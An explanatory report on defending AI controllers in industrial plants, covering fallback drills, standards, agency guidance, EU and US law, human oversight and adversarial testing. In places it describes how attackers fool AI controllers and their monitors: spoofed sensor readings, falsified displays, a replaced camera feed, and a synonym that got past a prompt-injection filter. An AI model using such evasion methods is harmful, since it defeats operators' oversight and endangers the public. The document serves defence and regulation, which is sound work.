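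People who know the plant can still do a lot without automation. After Hurricane Sandy cut the power in Lower Manhattan in 2012, the data centre operator Zayo had to switch off part of its cooling to save a struggling generator, according to ES Magazine. The temperature passed 100 °F. Staff set up fans, opened windows and shut down some equipment, and no customer lost service. The magazine recommends calculating beforehand how fast a room will heat up, so that nobody has to do it minutes before switching off a chiller.

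Drills can test whether operators can run the process manually and measure how long they take to get from the first alarm to stable control. Once a quarter, a site could switch the AI off for a shift without warning the operators, while an engineer stands by to restore it. In a harder version, the display shows a plausible but false level, and the staff have to discover the error with a dipstick or a gauge on site. If operators need 50 minutes to reach stable control and the tank would overflow in 130, the plan works. If the process allows only ten minutes, more training won't close the gap, so the site needs a faster automatic fallback.

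Jeffries and colleagues add that operators should learn to consider an attack when equipment fails for no clear reason, and should know whom to call. They also want a written procedure for periods when the safety system is out of service, with people watching the process and ready to trigger the emergency shutdown by hand. Drills should include that case too, because staff then have to make a shutdown decision they usually leave to a machine.

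## What standards, law and official guidance require

A plant may run drills only if someone can require them, because they take up staff time and bring in no revenue. A law binds the parties it names from the date it applies. A technical standard is voluntary until a customer writes it into a contract or a law refers to it. Agency guidance is advice, although an insurer may later ask why a plant ignored it. The binding laws are much more general than the most detailed texts on AI in OT, which are advice.

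### IEC 62443-3-3 and NIST SP 800-82

IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Part 3-3, first published in 2013, lists what a whole system must be able to do at each of four security levels. Level 1 is meant to protect against accidental misuse, and level 4 against attacks by specialists with large resources.

To meet the communication integrity requirement, a system must be able to protect messages from alteration in transit. Only levels 3 and 4 require cryptography for this. At the lower levels, a site could meet this particular requirement with plain Modbus on a well-protected cable.

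Input validation means checking the form and content of every input that affects the process. On the five-metre tank, the PLC would reject a set point that contains letters or a level of 49 m, but a false level of 2.7 m passes because it is an ordinary value. The standard's explanatory text also recommends screening anything that goes to an interpreter, a program that executes text, so that data doesn't run as a command. Conventional interpreters accept only a fixed grammar, which a screening program can recognise. The same approach is harder to apply to prompt injection because a language model accepts any wording, and a single synonym was enough to get past Dorzhiev's filter.

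The standard also requires that the system be able to put its outputs into a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. The owner can choose to cut the power, hold the last good value or apply a fixed value. This is a useful minimum for fallback, but false readings that look normal may never trigger it.

NIST SP 800-82, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to OT security, adapts a general catalogue of federal security controls to industrial equipment. The catalogue includes input validation, and the guide adds fail-safe procedures for all OT systems, even those where a failure would do little harm. It notes that mechanical and analogue devices can provide them, as the float switch does on the tank. Private utilities do not have to follow the guide, but US federal agencies must apply the underlying catalogue, so much of the guide's content binds them.

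### The nine agencies' guidance on AI

In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies published the official guidance that deals most directly with AI controllers. Under its disclaimer, every action is voluntary. When announcing the guidance, NSA (2025) advised operators to integrate AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI directly or through a broker, so that the AI has no permanent access to the control network. Where data has to reach a business network, they recommend one-way transfer and a staging area that staff can audit. One-way transfer works well for an AI that predicts when a pump will wear out, but an AI controller, such as the one in Stockholm's schools, also has to send control signals back, which a strictly one-way link would block. A broker can handle the return path if a small program inside the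 plant fetches each proposed set point, checks that it is within range, and passes on nothing else.

The agencies also tell operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, such as when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety limit. These thresholds protect better against a faulty model than against false sensor readings. In the slow tank attack, the reported level stays at 1.00 m, so the AI's measured performance is perfect while the tank fills.

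Logs should record the AI's inputs and outputs, with the time of each, under an identity separate from those of users and machines.

The agencies advise limiting how far AI actively controls equipment without a person taking part in the decision (a "human in the loop"). They say more firmly that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The reinforcement-learning agents at the Fadhili gas plant have more control than the agencies advise, although Yokogawa left the safety functions in the existing control system.

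Operators can use contracts to make some of this advice binding on vendors. The agencies suggest terms that let the operator switch off AI features and require the vendor to disclose signs that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. They also suggest asking whether the product can run without a constant connection to the vendor. Large utilities can negotiate such terms more easily than small ones.

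### Zero trust and the truth of a reading

Zero trust is a security approach that assumes an intruder is already inside the network and grants access only after checking identity, context and risk. In its April 2026 guide, CISA warns that applying zero trust to operational technology (OT) exactly as in office IT is neither reasonable nor feasible, because a blocked login can stop a physical process. The guide is non-binding and written mainly for US government organisations.

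Some of CISA's recommendations fit AI controllers well. Permissions can apply to individual data points inside a PLC, so an AI could write the set point of one tank and only read everything else. Each network zone should be able to run its essential functions without outside networks, so a building or plant controlled by a cloud AI must keep working when the connection is cut. CISA also calls emergency access non-negotiable and suggests short-lived, strictly audited "break-glass" accounts that staff use only when normal access fails. An attacker who obtains such an account bypasses the other access rules, so every use should set off an alarm.

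Zero trust mainly checks who may connect and what they may do. The level sensor with a board under it passes because it has a valid identity and permission to send its reading. In its guide, CISA recommends detectors that compare behaviour with a definition of what is valid, which can include plausibility checks, but leaves each site to choose the physical limits.

### European law and its dates

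EU law places most of its product duties on manufacturers and suppliers. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Under its clause on protection against corruption, connecting another device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in that software. Its control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard. These duties would cover the loading of altered braking software into a warehouse vehicle. It is less clear how far they cover a copied floor code, which corrupts nothing inside the vehicle.

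The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including PLCs, networked sensors and building controllers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties start, manufacturers must also protect data, commands, programs and configuration against changes that the user has not authorised. This could gradually end the sale of controllers that accept a write command from anyone. Controllers already installed can stay as they are unless someone substantially modifies them.

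The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, such systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make them robust. It also calls for countermeasures, "where appropriate", against inputs designed to make a model err, which is the closest any of these laws comes to a rule about deceptive inputs.

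The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties because the supporting standards and national authorities were late. Many older summaries therefore give the wrong dates.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation in general | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
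| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

Freshfields notes that critical infrastructure is in the group with the December 2027 date. AI in machinery now follows a separate route. The European Commission must write the AI Act's relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes as relocating the protection. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that systems already on the market generally come under the high-risk duties only after a significant change in design. Under the regulation, the same applies to new units of an existing model, so a supplier could still sell an unchanged 2027 dosing controller in 2029 without coming under those duties.

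The 2026 amendment also narrowed the term "safety component", which determines whether much industrial AI is high-risk. The term excludes AI used solely for comfort, efficiency or optimising performance, with no bearing on safety, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. An AI that adjusts a chemical dose to save money could therefore qualify. Its supplier might argue that a separate trip would stop the pump before anyone was harmed, but it is not yet settled how much weight that argument carries.

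A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, so the supplier does not have to prove the same thing twice. But a product can protect every command and program against unauthorised change and still act on a false temperature reading from a heated thermostat. Relying on this rule is therefore safe only if someone also tests how the AI responds to such readings.

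### Binding rules in the United States

The United States regulates OT security sector by sector. Operators of the high-voltage grid must follow mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. One standard, CIP-012, requires them to protect real-time monitoring data, including sensor data, against unauthorised changes as it travels between control centres. It doesn't cover the link from a substation to the control centre, or the sensor itself. The Transportation Security Administration has issued binding directives to critical pipelines since 2021 and to railways since 2022. These cover matters such as separating networks and controlling access.

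Water systems have weaker rules. Since 2018, federal law has required those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and to certify every five years that they have done so, but it doesn't require any particular protection. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to go further in 2023 but rescinded its order after Republican-led states and industry groups sued, according to SEJ's *Hacks on U.S. Water Supply Follow Years of Warnings and Neglect* (2026).

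The July 2026 attacks reopened the argument over regulating water utilities. CISA urged but did not order utilities to take exposed PLCs off the internet as soon as possible. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water* (Jones, 2026) reports that support grew for both stricter oversight and more money. On 10 August, Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act. *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) reports that the bill would let the EPA require utilities to fix vulnerabilities the agency identifies, and would make security evaluations compulsory for large utilities. Schiff's office hoped to attach the bill to a larger package before the end of the year.

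Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible, argued that utilities need resources because they lack the capacity to deal with the threat. Her objection is serious, since most of the country's 150,000 water and wastewater providers are small. A utility with three operators can't run its own certificate authority, but it can take a PLC off the internet, set a password and turn the mode switch to "run". Those steps would have stopped much of what intruders did in 2026. Making a short list of such steps compulsory would cost little, while anything more demanding would need money and outside staff.

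*The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) proposes a similar division, with stronger defences at large utilities, hands-on help for smaller ones and federal support for both. Some help has begun without a new law. By late November, a new group was connecting utilities in 26 states with free assistance (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*).

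### What a human in the loop can add

Several of these texts rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. The nine agencies give good reasons for this: operators know the context, can notice errors, and keep their skills by taking part. Under the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and stop it.

The argument depends on the person knowing something the AI does not. At Oldsmar the operator did, because the display was accurate and he could see that the set point was absurd, but the intruders of 2026 altered the displays as well.

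Suppose a waterworks uses an AI to dose sodium hydroxide, which raises the water's pH. The true pH is 7.5, but an attacker holds the reading at 6.8, so the AI proposes a larger dose and asks for approval. The operator sees 6.8 on the screen and approves, as any competent operator would. The approval adds no information to the decision because the operator relied on the same false reading as the AI, but the log will show that a human authorised the overdose.

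The agencies suggest showing the AI's monitoring data in the existing operator displays, which spares staff another screen. But an attacker who controls a display can then falsify both the process readings and the AI's monitoring data.

Some systems also make too many decisions for staff to review each one. The hotel system that Ali and colleagues describe makes a decision for each of 104 cooling units every five minutes, or 29,952 a day. Approving them all at five seconds each would take almost 42 hours of work a day. Staff can instead set limits for such a system and deal with exceptions.

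These objections rule out relying on approval by someone who sees only the AI's own data, but a person with separate instruments can still provide a useful check. At the waterworks, an operator can take a sample after the dosing point and test it with a handheld meter. If staff do this every hour and the test takes ten minutes, they find a false reading at most 70 minutes after it starts to affect the dosing. If the water takes at least two hours to reach the first customer, they have at least 50 minutes to stop the pump and close the outlet. To avoid detection, an attacker would also have to tamper with the handheld meter, which a network intrusion wouldn't do.

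The agencies come close to this when they recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors, including their own senses. Occupants of an office building already provide such a check without training, because a worker who feels cold and phones the caretaker is giving information about the temperature that didn't come through the building's network.

Human checks are possible when a process is slow. A warehouse vehicle moving at 2 m/s travels 3 m in the 1.5 seconds a person takes to react, then needs another 2 m to brake. A person watching a fleet of 100 vehicles cannot prevent a collision by reacting to what they see. The Machinery Regulation gives the supervisor of an autonomous vehicle a more realistic role, which includes stopping it, restarting it or moving it to a safe position. The supervisor may do these things only while able to see the vehicle's working area, directly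 or indirectly. An indirect view can be a camera feed, which an intruder could replace with a recording of an empty aisle.

A requirement for a human in the loop is worth little unless it also specifies which measurement the person can make without the AI's data and how long they have to make it.

### A warehouse fleet, an office building and a dosing line

The same false reading can fall under different rules depending on the equipment. In the table, the dosing line belongs to a public waterworks.

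| | Warehouse fleet | Office building | Chemical dosing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main EU product law | Machinery Regulation and Cyber Resilience Act | Cyber Resilience Act for the controllers | Cyber Resilience Act for the PLC and networked sensors |
| High-risk AI in the EU? | If its failure could injure someone, through the machinery rules | Usually not, if it only saves energy | Probably, from 2 December 2027 |
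| US federal cybersecurity rule | None specific to such fleets | None specific to private offices | Risk assessment above 3,300 people served |
| Sensible predetermined output | Vehicle brakes and stands still | Default set point or heating curve | Dosing pump off and outlet closed |
| Independent human check | Somebody in the aisle with a stop button | Occupants and a thermometer | Handheld meter and a water sample |

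The most detailed safety law applies to the fleet because its vehicles are machines that can hit people. An AI that only plans routes may fall outside the high-risk rules, even though false position data could lead it to send two vehicles into the same aisle. The manufacturer then has to rely on the vehicles' own obstacle sensors to prevent a collision.

The lighter treatment of the office is mostly right, since a false temperature reading there usually causes discomfort and a higher energy bill. But if the same AI also controls smoke extraction, a failure could endanger people, and the lighter treatment is no longer appropriate. An owner who adds smoke extraction to an energy-saving system may change the system's legal category without realizing it.

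Whether the AI Act classes the AI on a dosing line as high-risk depends on where the pump is used. The Act's list of critical infrastructure includes the supply of water, so an AI that protects the dose at a waterworks can be high-risk. The list doesn't cover an AI that does the same job for an identical pump dosing cleaning fluid in a food factory, which would have to qualify in another way, for instance through machinery law. In the United States, drinking-water law limits what the water may contain, so the utility is responsible for the result of a false reading even if no rule required it to detect one.

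The voluntary texts apply to all three systems and treat them much more alike than the laws do. A company that operates in several countries may find it simpler to choose an IEC 62443 security level for each site and write it into every contract than to work out each law's minimum requirements.

### Tests with false readings

None of these laws, standards and guides specifies a test that feeds the AI plausible false readings and measures the effect on the process. Some come close. The nine agencies recommend attacking the AI system in exercises and including adversarial inputs in threat models. Part 4-1 of IEC 62443 requires suppliers to test products with malformed or unexpected input, but a plausible false reading, such as a pH of 6.8, is neither. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist for the AI Act, includes robustness reports from tests under difficult or imperfect conditions,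 but a supplier could produce such a report by testing with a noisy sensor and no attacker.

The difference matters because a model can behave as expected on ordinary data and still change its output when somebody perturbs the input, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. In the earlier example of 20 temperature readings, a test with random noise alone would have missed most of the danger from coordinated errors.

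A usable test must specify which inputs the attacker controls, for how long, and how far the physical process may move before something stops it. For the dosing line, testers could send the treated water to waste, hold the reported pH at 6.8 and let the AI respond. The line passes if dosing stops before the true pH reaches the site's limit, for example 8.5. For a warehouse vehicle, they could add 3 m to every lidar distance and put a foam block in the vehicle's path. For the office, they could raise one zone's thermostat reading by 4 °C over a winter weekend and check whether anyone notices before Monday.

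Regulators have a fair reason not to prescribe numerical limits, since a limit that suits one plant would be useless at another. They could still prescribe the form of the test and let each site set its own limits. The delayed European standards are an obvious place to do this. Until a standard includes such a test, buyers can write one into the purchase contract. The contract can require that the supplier attend the test and that an instrument the AI doesn't use measure the true value.
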